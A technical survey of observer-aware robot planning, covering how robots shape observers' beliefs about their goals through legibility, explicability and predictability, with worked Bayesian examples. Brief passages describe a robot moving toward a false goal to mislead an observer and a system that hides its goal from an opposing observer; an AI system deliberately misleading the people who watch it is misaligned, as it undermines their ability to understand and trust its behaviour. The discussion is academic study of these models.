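# Observer-aware planning for several or uncertain human observers

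## One robot and several people watching it

Observer-aware planning is a branch of robotics and automated planning in which a robot chooses its actions based partly on what they will lead people to believe about it. An observer is a person who watches the robot and draws conclusions from what it does, without taking part in the task.

*Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation* (Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni, 2022) simulates a robot waiter in a 3D restaurant. The robot starts on the left side with one order, and two tables stand to the right, an upper and a lower one on the floor plan. Five diners sit around the lower table in seats A to E, each facing a different way, and each would like to know early whether the food is coming to them. Taylor et al. showed 300 online participants the robot's approach as it would look from each seat. While a video ran, the participant moved a slider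 to report which table the robot seemed to be heading for.

The seats gave very different views. One path to the lower table, computed for an imaginary observer who sees the whole room, was in view 25% of the time from seat A, 41% from seat D and all of the time from seat E. The shortest route is enough to deliver the food, but it may not show anyone where the robot is going until late. A route that makes this clear to the diner in seat E may run largely behind the back of the diner in seat A.

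### Planning with a watcher in mind

To plan, a robot needs a description of its task that a computer can search. When actions can go wrong, this is usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP lists the states the world can be in (for the waiter, the floor tile it stands on), the actions the robot can take (roll one tile in some direction, or wait), the probability of each next state after each action (the wheels may slip), and a reward for each step, which is often negative to penalize time or distance. A discount factor can make later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the future depends only on the present state, regardless of how the robot reached it.

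A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, as in "on this tile, roll right." A history-dependent policy can also use the history, which is the whole sequence of states and actions so far. If the robot waiter only has to deliver, a stationary policy does as well as a history-dependent one, because the best route to the table from a given tile doesn't depend on how the robot reached that tile.

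When someone is watching, the robot has to plan with its history as well as its current position, because the observer's beliefs depend on the path it took. Suppose the waiter is midway between the two tables. If it came in a straight line, the diners cannot yet tell which table it is heading for. If it first dipped towards the lower table and then came back to the same tile, they may well think it is now heading for the upper one. *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) defines an observer-aware MDP, in which the reward depends on the belief that the robot assumes an observer holds.

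The robot has to compute that belief from an observer model, which is its assumption about what one observer can see, believed at the start, and expects a robot with a given goal to do. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) distinguish the robot's own model of its goal, abilities and costs from the human's picture of the robot. The robot has no direct access to that picture and works with an estimate of it. If the estimate is bad, a robot waiter can carry out its plan perfectly and still mislead the diner. The robot also needs its own model, because the human may expect things that it cannot do, or can do only at great cost.

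### What a movement can make clear

Legibility is how strongly the robot's behaviour so far leads an observer to believe in its true goal. More generally, the observer may be guessing any hidden fact about the robot, such as an ability, and the field calls this fact the robot's type. Suppose the waiter's order is for the lower table, but the diners do not know which table it is for. The direct route runs between the tables for a while, so at first it is consistent with either destination. If the waiter curves towards the lower table from the start, it travels a little further, but within the first few metres the upper table becomes an unlikely destination. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) gives the same example with a robot hand, which bends away from the object it is not reaching for.

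Explicability is how well the robot's behaviour fits something the observer expected it might do. If the diners know that the food is for the lower table, they expect the waiter to drive straight there, so doing that is explicable. The waiter may have a good reason to loop around the back of the room instead, for instance because its arm sticks out and would hit a wall on the direct route. But the detour looks pointless to a diner who doesn't know about the arm.

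Predictability is how easily an observer can guess what the robot will do next. Suppose a pillar stands between the waiter and the lower table, with equally short routes around it on the left and right. Both routes make sense, so both are explicable. If the waiter rolls up to the pillar before choosing a side, the diners can't tell which way it will go until then. If it moves to the left at once, only one sensible route remains, and the diner on that side can pull in a chair.

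These properties can conflict. The early curve that makes the goal clear also departs from the route a diner would expect a waiter to take to the lower table. In their user studies, Dragan and Srinivasa found that a robot often has to depart somewhat from the expected motion to convey its goal, but that departing too far confuses people and makes them less confident in what the robot is doing.

### Not knowing the robot, not knowing the observer, and having several observers

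The word "uncertainty" can refer to several different problems that are easily confused. Here, the diner does not know where the robot waiter is going, but the robot knows its own goal. When the robot plans with a belief in this setting, it is using its reconstruction of what the diner believes. Miura and Zilberstein stress that this differs from the better-known partially observable MDP, which models robots that cannot fully see their own surroundings and in which the belief is the robot's own.

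The waiter may also be unsure about the diner. The person in seat C could be a regular who knows that the robot always keeps to the wall, or a first-time visitor who expects a straight line, and the same early turn would mean different things to each. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019), a paper on robots that explain their plans, describes earlier systems that dealt with this by giving the robot a set of possible human models. It notes that such a robot must either find out which model is right, perhaps by asking many questions, or supply enough information to cover them all. In the notation of Sreedharan and colleagues, a model with *k* uncertain details stands for 2^*k* possible models, so ten uncertain details about what the diner assumes give 1,024.

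Having several observers is a separate difficulty from being uncertain about one, and it remains even when the robot knows each observer perfectly. The waiter may have an exact model of all five diners, but one path can still lead them to five different conclusions. Asking questions would help with a single unknown diner, but it doesn't help here because no single model fits all five.

A poor plan also has different consequences in the two cases. Suppose the waiter doesn't know whether a regular or a visitor is in seat C, and allows for both. If it is the regular, a path that would have confused the visitor confuses nobody. If instead the regular is in seat C and the visitor is in seat D, the same path confuses the visitor. The two cases can look alike when written formally, since in both the robot has a list of observer models, perhaps weighted, and needs one plan for the whole list. But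 with one unknown diner, a weight is the probability that the model is the true one, while with several diners it is how much that person's understanding should count. A busy restaurant involves both problems, since there are several diners and the robot is unsure about each of them.

### How observers differ

Diners differ first in what they believe before the robot waiter moves. Someone who ordered twenty minutes ago thinks the robot is probably coming to their table, while someone still reading the menu thinks it probably isn't. If the robot curves towards their table, the first diner's belief is confirmed, but the second diner has to change their mind.

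Observers also differ in how they expect a robot with a given goal to act, and so in what they take as a sign of the goal. After the trials, Taylor and colleagues asked participants how they had worked out which table the robot was approaching. Of the comments, 158 mentioned its direction of movement, 92 its eyes or where it was looking, and 63 its distance from the tables. One participant could mention several cues, so the counts do not divide participants into groups. They do give some reason for caution about the study's observer model, which did not directly use direction of movement, the most common cue. The model instead scored each goal by the efficiency of a route to it through the robot's current position.

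The study gave every seat a fixed 120-degree field of view, and viewers could not turn their heads, which probably made the diners' views more unequal than they would be in a real restaurant. When the researchers computed a path to the lower table specifically for seat A, the share of time the robot was in that diner's view rose from 25% to 43%. Participants often understood a path to the upper table less well when it was made for another seat than when it was made for their own, but follow-up tests found no reliable difference of this kind for the lower table.

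Taylor and Admoni (2021), in *Now You See It*, proposed restaurants as a test scene because many people are present and each has a different view. Groups at a table raise this problem even when everyone is close to the robot. *One Soy Latte for Daniel* (2024) studied a robot waiter serving groups of customers. The robot conveyed its intention more accurately when, besides displaying the order, it adapted its path and stopping place to the recipient. People in the same group still experienced the interaction differently.

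### Where the ideas came from

The modern definitions of legible and predictable robot motion come from papers that Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa published in 2013. Their setting was a robot arm reaching for one of several objects near a human collaborator. They based the definitions on two inferences that psychologists distinguish. Legible motion helps an observer infer the goal from the action, as when we see someone pour beans into a grinder and infer that they want coffee. Predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects, as when we know that someone wants coffee and expect them to put beans in the grinder. In a 2014 article that combines two of the 2013 papers, Dragan and Srinivasa compare legible motion to the careful handwriting we use when others have to read the page, and predictable motion to the habitual scrawl that our friends would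 expect to find in our diaries.

A robot does more than move, and two quite different plans can involve the same motions. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) therefore studied task plans, which are sequences of actions such as fetching, loading and storing. In their opening example, a robot told to darken a room can lower the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. Breaking the bulbs may take the least effort if the robot has trouble moving about, but it would baffle the human even though they know the goal.

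A person's picture of the robot is hidden, so Zhang and colleagues had people go through plans step by step and label each action with the task it seemed to serve, rather than trying to write that picture down. An action without a label counted as inexplicable, and in their evaluation a plan's explicability was the share of its actions that were labelled. A rover that drives to a neighbouring square and straight back for no visible reason would lose points for the return trip. A statistical model learned the labelling from people's labels and could then score new plans before the robot carried them out.

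By this time, researchers were using these terms inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues noted that legibility, as Dragan's group used the term, was analogous to their own predictability. Dragan's predictable motion matches what an observer expects given the goal, which sounds much like explicability. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018; presented at a planning conference in 2019) sorted the terms by what the observer is unsure of. Legibility reduces ambiguity about the robot's goal. Predictability takes the goal as known and reduces ambiguity about the plan. Explicability also takes the goal as known, and measures how close the plan comes to what the observer expected. Under this scheme, a plan can be explicable without being predictable, as in the pillar example, or predictable without being explicable, as when an odd opening move leaves only one way to finish.

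In their taxonomy, Chakraborti and colleagues also criticised the labelling method, because someone who can say what each action is for may not have expected the plan. They doubted that expectations learned from a crowd would suit an individual, because people's expectations of task plans vary widely. This second doubt matters more when several people are watching. The taxonomy's three terms are still largely in use, and *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) takes them from it.

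Nearly all of this work assumed one observer whom the robot already knew. Dragan and Srinivasa represented the observer's expectations by a single cost function, a formula for which motions count as efficient, and said that a key challenge was to find the function each observer has in mind. The studies that Chakraborti and colleagues surveyed had a passive observer and a single encounter, and most of the cooperative ones let the observer see the whole plan. Miura and Zilberstein explicitly assumed that the observer only watches, that the robot knows how the observer perceives and reasons, and that the observer sees every state and action. These restrictions made the problem simpler than fully modeling two interacting agents. Lepers and colleagues kept the single passive human but no longer assumed that the person sees everything.

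Taylor and colleagues considered five seats but computed each path for one diner at a time, and wrote that it was not clear how to combine several fields of view. Planning for one observer has largely remained the default. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) lists differing task models and unequal information among the reasons people find robots hard to understand, but still frames the planning problem around "a human observer". Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues do plan for several observers at once in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026). They note that legible motion planners generally score a whole trajectory, which assumes that someone sees it from start to finish.

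## How an observer's belief enters the planning problem

Miura and Zilberstein let the reward depend on an observer's belief and leave the rest of the MDP unchanged. The robot then needs a way to work out that belief from its own behaviour.

### The observer-aware MDP

Formally, an observer-aware MDP (OAMDP) is a tuple ⟨*S*, *A*, *T*, *γ*, *ι*, *Θ*, *B*, *R*⟩. The first five parts come from an ordinary MDP: the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the initial state. The other parts describe the observer and what the robot wants them to believe:

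- *Θ* is a finite set of types. For the waiter it could be {upper table, lower table}.
- *B* is a function from histories to beliefs. It takes everything the robot has done so far and returns a probability for each type.
- *R* is a reward that depends on the state, the action and the belief that *B* returns.

A solution is a policy that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards over some number of steps. The robot collects a reward at every step, so how early a belief changes affects the total. If the waiter should let the diners know it is coming to the lower table, convincing them on the third step earns more reward than convincing them on the tenth.

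*Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024) defines the reward as *λ* times a reward for the task plus (1 − *λ*) times a reward for the belief, with *λ* between 0 and 1. At *λ* = 1 the waiter ignores what the diners think, while at *λ* = 0 delivering the food matters only for its effect on the diners' beliefs.

Types can describe more than goals. In one 2021 example, a self-driving car approaches a crosswalk, and the pedestrian doesn't know whether the car has detected them, so the two types are "aware" and "not aware". Both types lose 1 point per step at a normal speed and 5 points at any other speed. The aware car also loses 1,000 points in a collision, while the unaware car plans as if that penalty did not exist. Each type therefore has its own MDP, which describes what the observer thinks a car of that type is trying to do.

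The definition leaves *B* open. It could be the comparison of route costs that Dragan and Srinivasa used, or a formula from research on goal recognition. But a robot with nine actions has about 3.5 billion possible action sequences after ten steps, so writing down a separate belief for each history is impractical. Miura and Zilberstein therefore concentrate on observers who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which needs only the previous belief and the latest step.

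### One update of the belief

Bayes' rule multiplies the old belief in each type by the probability of what just happened if the robot were of that type, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The probabilities are those the robot assumes the observer uses. Miura and Zilberstein get them from a model by the psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, who found in 2009 that people's ratings of an agent's possible goals correlated well with beliefs computed by Bayes' rule.

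The calculation starts by solving the MDP for each type. This gives a number *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each state and action, which is the total reward a robot of that type can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts optimally from then on. A formula called softmax turns these numbers into action probabilities:

probability of *a* in *s* = exp(*βQ*(*s*, *a*)) / sum of exp(*βQ*(*s*, *a′*)) over all actions *a′*

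The observer assigns higher probability to actions that better serve the type's task, but still gives poor actions some probability. The parameter *β* sets how reliably the observer expects the robot to choose well. At *β* = 0, every action is equally probable under every type, so the observer learns nothing from the robot's choices. At a very high *β*, one small detour can almost rule out a goal.

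The effect of *β* depends on the scale of the rewards. Miura and Zilberstein use 1 in their mazes but 0.25 at the crosswalk, where the actions' values differ much more. Lepers and colleagues use what amounts to *β* = 100, but their observer still doesn't expect near-perfect choices. Each move in their mazes subtracts only 0.01 points, so an action that adds two moves to the route is roughly 14% as probable as the best one.

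One of Miura and Zilberstein's mazes has two possible goals, A and B. The robot can stay where it is or move in any of eight compass directions. In the starting position, with *β* = 1, the observer gives going south a probability of about 0.08 if the goal is A and 0.05 if it is B. Suppose the observer starts out undecided, and sees the robot choose south:

- Goal A: 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.040
- Goal B: 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025
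- New belief in A: 0.040 / (0.040 + 0.025) ≈ 0.62

Going south is improbable under both goals, but the observer still learns something because it is 1.6 times as probable under A. This likelihood ratio multiplies the observer's prior odds on A, so its effect depends on their prior belief. A belief of 0.8 in A rises to about 0.86. A belief of 0.2 rises to about 0.29, so that observer still thinks B is more likely. The two published probabilities are approximate. If they are rounded to two decimals, the undecided observer's new belief could be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.65.

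This calculation assumes that the observer can tell which way the robot tried to go. In the experiments, however, the observer sees only where the robot ends up, and the robot in this maze veers left or right of its intended direction with probability 0.15 each. The update must therefore sum over all the actions that could have brought the robot to that tile. Suppose the other actions that could have led to the southern tile have a combined probability of 0.20 under either goal. Landing there then has probability 0.7 × 0.08 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.086 under A and 0.065 under B, and the undecided observer's belief in A rises only to 0.57.

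The 2024 paper has a more practical example, in which a robot arm sorts waste and sometimes drops things into the wrong bin. The observer isn't sure whether the robot knows that diapers go in the trash bin rather than the compost. A diaper in the compost could mean that the robot doesn't know or that the arm slipped, so the observer can conclude less from it when the arm is less reliable.

Movement alone can't separate some types. In a second maze, with five possible goals, a first step to the northeast is the best choice for three goals and a poor choice for the other two. After that step, the observer considers those two less likely, but the other three remain equally likely. Miura and Zilberstein therefore let the robot send messages as well, such as "green" for a green goal, and the observer uses the same update for these. In their experiments, the observer assumes that the robot sends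 a true message with probability 0.4, a false one with probability 0.1, and otherwise nothing. If "green", "blue", "square" and "circle" are all available, "green" is four times as probable for a green goal as for a blue one.

With this kind of update, the robot no longer has to remember its whole history. Lepers and colleagues explain that an OAMDP becomes an ordinary MDP if each state pairs the physical state with the observer's current belief. The waiter on a tile between the two tables is then in one state if the diner is undecided and in another if the diner is 80% sure. Because there are infinitely many possible beliefs, *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) divides them into a regular grid.

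### Why this is not a partially observable MDP

The pair of state and belief closely resembles the partially observable MDP (POMDP), the model for robots that can't fully see their surroundings. The belief in a POMDP is the robot's own, though, and the robot has to predict its next observation from it. In an OAMDP, the next state depends only on the actual state and the action, and the observer then updates their belief based on what happened.

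Miura and Zilberstein considered whether one could rewrite an OAMDP as a POMDP by treating the robot's type as hidden and its visible actions as observations. This fails because the probabilities are inconsistent. If the robot goes south, an observer who sees everything must see it go south, so that observation needs a probability of 1. The POMDP would give it at most the 0.08 from the maze, and no other observation is possible to account for the remaining probability. The 0.08 is the observer's estimate of how likely the robot is to choose south, but the robot makes that choice deliberately.

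OAMDPs also differ from standard POMDPs in their rewards. In a standard POMDP, the reward for a belief is a weighted average of the rewards for the possible states, so it is linear in the belief. An OAMDP allows any function of the belief. Miura and Zilberstein, for example, use the negative distance between the observer's belief and complete certainty in the true type. Suppose there are three tables and the diner gives the right one a probability of 0.5. If they give the other 0.5 to a single wrong table, the reward is about −0.71, whichever wrong table it is. If they split it evenly between the two wrong tables, the reward is about −0.61. A linear reward would also have to be −0.71 for the split belief, because that belief is the average of the other two.

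Many POMDP algorithms depend on this linearity, so they can't be used directly. Lepers and colleagues add that the best achievable value can jump between neighbouring beliefs. Some versions of the POMDP reward a robot for its belief, for example to make it gather information, but that belief is still the robot's own.

### The assumptions behind a single belief

A more general model would treat the diner as a second agent. In an interactive POMDP, each agent has beliefs about the physical state and about the other agents, who may be modelling it in turn. Miura and Zilberstein prove that an interactive POMDP reduces to an OAMDP under five assumptions:

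1. The observer is passive, and has no action except doing nothing.
2. The robot knows the observer model.
3. The observer sees every state and every action of the robot.
4. The robot sees every state.
5. The reward takes the form of *R*, applied to the belief that *B* returns.

The proof is by induction over time steps. At the start, the robot knows the physical state and the observer's mental state, so only one combination of the two is possible. After each action, the robot sees the new physical state, knows that the observer saw it too, and knows how the observer will update, so again only one combination is possible. The robot therefore never needs probabilities over the observer's mental states, which are what make the interactive model so complex.

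The diners in the restaurant have unequal views, which breaks the assumption that the observer sees everything. The maze experiments relax this assumption slightly, since the observer doesn't see which way the robot tried to go. Lepers and colleagues let the observer miss much more, but their robot still knows what the observer saw, so it can compute the observer's belief. If the waiter can't tell whether a diner glanced up from the menu, it doesn't know what the diner saw and can't compute the diner's belief.

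The assumption that the robot knows the observer model fails when the observer is unknown. If the person in seat C could be a regular or a first-time visitor, they could hold either of two beliefs after each step, and the robot needs to know how probable each is.

The assumption that the observer is passive fails when the person reacts to the robot. For example, a diner who sees a robot waiter coming may stand up to make room, which changes the robot's route. In Miura and Zilberstein's crosswalk example, the pedestrian moves forward with probability 0.9 at each step, whatever the car does. They concede that this isn't strictly true of pedestrians, but consider it reasonable for planning because the car has to adapt to the pedestrian, not the other way round. This may be enough to avoid a collision, but it is less satisfactory if the car slows down early so that the pedestrian will feel safe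 to cross, because the model can't represent the pedestrian crossing sooner as a result. A model that included reactions would also let a robot work out when being clear helps nobody, so that it could avoid an unnecessary detour.

### Observers who suspect an audience

The softmax rule also assumes that the observer doesn't suspect the robot of choosing its movements to influence them. The diner judges each movement by how well it serves a delivery to one table or the other, but the waiter is choosing its movements for their effect on the diner. As Lepers and colleagues point out, the robot's behaviour then probably won't match any of the observer's types exactly.

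Miura and Zilberstein call this the keyhole setting and show how it can fail with an example of deception. A robot whose real goal is X first moves towards Y to mislead the observer, but an observer who suspects a trick may conclude that the goal is X. An observer may also suspect an honest robot. Suppose the observer in the maze thinks the robot wants to mislead them, and so swaps the two probabilities for going south. The robot goes south to show that its goal is A and expects the observer's belief in A to rise to 0.62, but it falls to 0.38.

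The assumption can also fail with friendly observers. A regular who knows that the waiter tries to be clear may take a slight curve as strong evidence, since only a robot bound for their table would make it. The softmax model would underestimate how much this diner learns, and the waiter would make larger detours than necessary. The regular might also take a straight path as evidence that the robot is going elsewhere, because a robot coming to their table would normally have curved by now.

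Sometimes the computed plan would itself reveal that the robot is trying to influence the observer. In one of Lepers and colleagues' mazes, the observer can see only one row of cells. The robot returns to the same visible cell several times before going to its goal, because in the model this increases the observer's belief in that goal. A real person would probably wonder why the robot kept coming back.

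The 2024 paper by Miura and Zilberstein describes the problem in terms of levels of reasoning. A level-0 robot just does its task. A level-1 observer assumes the robot is at level 0, and a level-2 robot plans for that observer. An observer who expects a level-2 robot is at level 3, and the robot would have to plan at level 4 to inform them well. The OAMDP allows this because *B* can be any function, but it takes more computation. A level-1 observer model requires solving an ordinary MDP for each type, while a level-3 model requires solving an OAMDP for each type. Miura and Zilberstein leave open how much of this reasoning people do, and say that observer models still need testing in user studies.

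### Several known observers

If the robot knows several observers and each satisfies all of these assumptions, it can keep one belief per observer. Observer *i* has their own function *B*ᵢ, starting belief, and expectations of what each type would do. The reward becomes *R*(*s*, *a*, *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ), which depends on all the beliefs together. This extension is a derivation from the single-observer model, not a published result.

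When the robot moves, each observer's new belief depends only on their old belief and on the step they have just seen. The robot's next position depends only on its current position and its action. So the current position and the list of beliefs are enough to predict the next position and the next list. The planning problem is therefore again an ordinary MDP, with states ⟨*s*, *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ⟩.

In the maze example, a second observer might give going south a probability of 0.04 under goal A and 0.06 under goal B. Both observers start out undecided. If the robot goes south, the first observer's belief in A rises to 0.62 and the second's falls to 0.40. Whether going south is a good step depends on how *R* weighs the two observers' beliefs.

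The original definition could also cover this case if we treated the five diners as one imaginary observer who guesses a list of five answers. With two tables there are 32 possible lists, so this observer would need 32 types. Tracking the diners' beliefs separately takes only five numbers.

The extension needs one new assumption, that the observers don't learn from each other. If the diner in seat D sees the diner in seat E clear a space on the table, D may conclude that the food is coming, even if the robot has done nothing new. An update based only on the robot's behaviour would miss this change in D's belief.

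Sometimes the robot doesn't need to track every observer's belief separately. If all the observers see everything and expect the same behavior from each type, and differ only in their starting beliefs, then each step has the same likelihood ratio for all of them. As long as nobody has ruled out a type from the start, the robot can track one person's belief and calculate the others from it. These conditions don't hold in the restaurant, where Taylor and colleagues found that what diners could see of the room affected their inferences more than where they sat relative to the diner the robot had planned its path for. The robot therefore can't assume that people sitting near that diner will draw the same conclusions as that diner.

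Two published systems come close to the list of beliefs. In *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2020) plan for two observers with different sensors and store both observers' beliefs at every point in the search. But they assume that each action has only one possible outcome, and they represent a belief as the set of states an observer considers possible, without probabilities. Their robot also signals its goal to one observer while hiding it from the other, who is an opponent. Yammanuru and colleagues use probabilities and compute each observer's belief from the part of the path that observer can see. However, they optimize a whole path through open space rather than a policy that can respond when a movement goes wrong.

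## Legibility, explicability and predictability as uses of one belief

A robot that can compute what an observer believes can use that belief to make its goal clear, to judge whether the observer can make sense of it at all, and to work out what they expect it to do next. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) derives legibility, explicability and predictability from a single belief.

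Earlier work had defined explicability, predictability and legibility for different kinds of observer. In research on explicability, the observer had one model of the robot, which could be wrong. In research on predictability, the observer had a single correct model, and in research on legibility, several models, one of which was correct. No single observer fitted all three definitions, so a robot had no common scale for trading one property against another.

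### One planning problem with an exchangeable cost

Sreedharan and colleagues define a generalized human-aware planning problem with five parts, ⟨*M*ᴿ, 𝕄, *P*₀, *P*ℓ, *C*⟩:

- *M*ᴿ is the robot's actual model, which covers its actions and their effects, its costs, its goal and its starting state.
- 𝕄 is the set of models that the observer thinks the robot might have.
- *P*₀ is the observer's starting belief over those models.
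- *P*ℓ gives the probability that the observer assigns to each behaviour under each model.
- *C* is a cost that depends on what the robot is trying to achieve.

A solution is a behaviour that the robot can actually carry out and that minimizes *C*. The models in 𝕄 serve as the types in an OAMDP, and the observer again sees everything and updates by Bayes' rule.

The set 𝕄 always includes *M*₀, the random-agent hypothesis, which is the observer's fallback explanation that the robot fits none of the models they had in mind, perhaps because it has broken down or has a task they never thought of. Sreedharan and colleagues represent it by a robot acting at random, so every possible behaviour has the same small probability. They assume the observer initially considers *M*₀ less likely than the other models.

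Let *h* be the robot's behaviour so far, *f* everything it will actually do from then on, and *θ* the detail it should convey, such as its goal. Up to constant factors, the three scores are:

- Explicability: the sum of *P*(*M* | *h*) over all models except *M*₀, which equals 1 − *P*(*M*₀ | *h*)
- Legibility: the sum of *P*(*M* | *h*) over all models except *M*₀ in which *θ* has its true value
- Predictability: the sum of *P*(*f* | *h*, *M*) × *P*(*M*) over all models

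Explicability is therefore the observer's confidence that at least one of their explanations fits. Legibility is their confidence in the explanations that are right about *θ*. Predictability is the probability they assign to the robot's actual continuation, averaged over the models.

For each property, *C* is a weighted sum of the shortfall (one minus the score) after each step. Large weights on the early steps make the robot reveal its goal soon. Putting all the weight on the last step gives the older kind of explicability, which was scored only on complete plans. Putting it all on step *k* lets the robot start with unexpected actions, as long as the observer can guess the rest of the plan after *k* steps.

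The OAMDP rewards are closely related to these scores. For explicability, Miura and Zilberstein add a random type *θ*₀ and use the reward −*b*(*θ*₀), where *b*(*θ*₀) is the observer's belief in that type. This reward is the explicability score minus 1, so it ranks behaviours identically. Their legibility reward is the negative distance to complete certainty in the true type, and it can rank behaviours differently from the legibility score. In the earlier example with three tables, the legibility score is 0.5 whether the rest of the diner's belief is on one wrong table or split between two, but the distance-based reward is higher for the split. With only two types, the distance is √2 times the probability of the wrong type, so the reward and the score rank behaviours identically.

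The new explicability score also agrees with the older definition, which compared a plan's cost with that of the best plan the observer could imagine. If the observer has just one model besides *M*₀ and expects lower-cost plans to be more probable, a finished plan becomes less explicable as its cost rises. But the new score also depends on the alternative plans. If someone clears away furniture and opens up many nearly direct routes, the observer will expect the robot to use one of those and will consider the same roundabout path less probable.

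In *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, an earlier version of the work, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) tested this with online participants. They showed people a path on two nearly identical maps, one of which allowed more routes to the goal, and analysed the responses of the 22 who had said they expected a straight line. On a scale from 0 (completely expected) to 10 (completely surprising), the path scored 8.2 on the map with more routes and 7.6 on the other (*p* = 0.04). The effect is in the predicted direction, but it is small and rests on few people.

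### Four paths through an office

The 2021 paper compares the scores using a robot office assistant. The robot can move down, left or right, but not up, and cannot revisit a cell. A floor manager watches it and thinks that it is going either for coffee or for mail, although there may be tasks the manager hasn't considered. It is actually going for coffee. The figure shows the first steps of four paths:

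- P1 is a good start for both coffee and mail.
- P2 is a good start for coffee and a poor one for mail.
- P3 is an equally bad start for both, but leads to a corridor that the robot would then follow in either case.
- P4 is a very bad start for coffee, and makes the mail impossible to reach.

The paper gives no probabilities for these paths, so this example uses invented ones to show how the scores arise. Suppose the manager initially assigns probability 0.495 to coffee, 0.495 to mail and 0.01 to the random-agent hypothesis, and that a random robot would produce each of these openings with probability 0.01.

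| Path | Probability if coffee | Probability if mail | Explicability | Legibility | Legibility if *M*₀ has zero prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 20% | 20% | above 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P2 | 20% | 1% | above 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| P3 | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| P4 | 0.01% | 0% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

P1 and P2 are about equally explicable, although P1 leaves the manager undecided between two explanations and P2 makes one nearly certain. Explicability requires only that the manager have some explanation. The 2020 paper also tested this by showing one group a path that suited both goals and another group a path that suited only coffee. On a seven-point scale of surprise, the groups averaged 2.2 and 1.9 respectively, with no significant difference (*p* = 0.4), but with about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

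P2 is the most legible path, as long as the manager allows that they may be wrong about the robot. P3 is the most predictable. It starts strangely and doesn't reveal the goal, but the manager can guess what comes next without knowing whether the goal is coffee or mail.

P3's advantage depends on which belief the predictability formula uses. The published version weights each model by *P*(*M*), which looks like the manager's starting belief. But after seeing *h*, the manager should use the updated belief, and P3 has made the random-agent hypothesis much more likely. Suppose the robot continues down the corridor with probability 0.9 under either goal and 0.1 if it is acting at random. The predictability of P3 is then 0.89 with the starting belief, but only 0.36 with the updated one. Sreedharan and colleagues expect *M*₀ to matter less for predictability because it treats all continuations alike.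 It doesn't change which continuation the manager finds most likely, but it does change how sure they are of it. The two predictability values would be equal if the corridor left the robot only one way to go, since even a random robot would have to take it.

### Why an inexplicable path is also illegible

If the manager is certain that the robot wants either coffee or mail, P4 is perfectly legible. It is a terrible way to get coffee, but it leaves the robot unable to reach the mail. Bayes' rule compares only the available explanations, so if the path has a probability of one in ten thousand under the coffee goal and zero under the mail goal, the manager concludes that the robot wants coffee. A zero prior on *M*₀ therefore permits absurd detours, because a planner can make the robot's path arbitrarily inefficient as long as the path would be even less likely under the other goals.

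A small prior on *M*₀, the random-agent hypothesis, changes the result. In the invented example, coffee gets a weight of 0.495 × 0.0001 = 0.0000495 after P4, while *M*₀ gets 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The manager's belief in coffee is therefore 0.33, and *M*₀ is the more likely explanation.

Sreedharan and colleagues state the general property as "inexplicable plans are also illegible". Explicability adds up the belief in all the ordinary models and legibility adds up only some of it, so explicability limits how high legibility can be. If the manager is only 33% sure that any of their explanations fits, they can't be more than 33% sure of the right one. The reverse doesn't hold, since P1 is explicable but not legible. With a zero prior on *M*₀, every path that the observer's models allow has an explicability of 1, so the limit has no effect.

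In the third study from 2020, 30 people saw an inexplicable path that ruled out the mail, much like P4. The older definition of legibility predicts that they would answer "coffee", but 27 of them said the robot was going for neither coffee nor mail. Of the 31 people who saw an explicable path to the coffee, 28 named the goal correctly. The researchers had told participants that the robot might have other tasks, and had added a plant and a trash bin to the map without explaining them. The result shows that people readily give up the listed goals when they know the list may be incomplete, but not how often they would do so without the hint.

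How far a robot can go also depends on the observer's prior on *M*₀, which the robot can't observe. If the manager's prior is 0.1% instead of 1%, with the rest still divided equally, their belief in coffee after P4 is 0.83 instead of 0.33. Someone who has worked with the robot for years may tolerate a detour that would make a newcomer think it was broken. An observer who knows that the robot is trying to be clear may also be more forgiving, though Sreedharan and colleagues note that this brings back the problem of people and robots reasoning about each other's reasoning.

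### Guessing one step at a time

The predictability formula requires the probability of the robot's whole remaining path. This works if the outcome of every action is certain, but if a robot waiter's wheels may slip, its remaining path is uncertain. Miura and Zilberstein point out that an OAMDP could treat each possible path as a type, but the number of types would grow exponentially.

In a much simpler definition from Dragan's group, a path is more predictable the lower its cost, so the robot only has to do its task efficiently. But if it has to cross an empty room by moving four cells across and four cells down, there are 70 equally short routes, and an observer who expects a short one still can't tell which it will take.

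Lepers, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors*, replace the whole path with a series of small guesses. At each step, the observer guesses the robot's next action. They know the task, choose the action that seems most probable, and pick at random if several are tied. The reward is the probability that this guess is right, minus 1:

- In a corridor, only one action makes sense, so the reward is 0.
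- In an open room where two directions are equally good, taking either gives −0.5.
- An action that the observer would never guess gives −1.

Without discounting, the total is minus the expected number of wrong guesses on the way to the goal. The robot can plan for slipping wheels as usual, because the observer guesses again from wherever the robot ends up. When the observer sees everything, their guess depends only on the robot's current state, so the robot doesn't need to remember its history.

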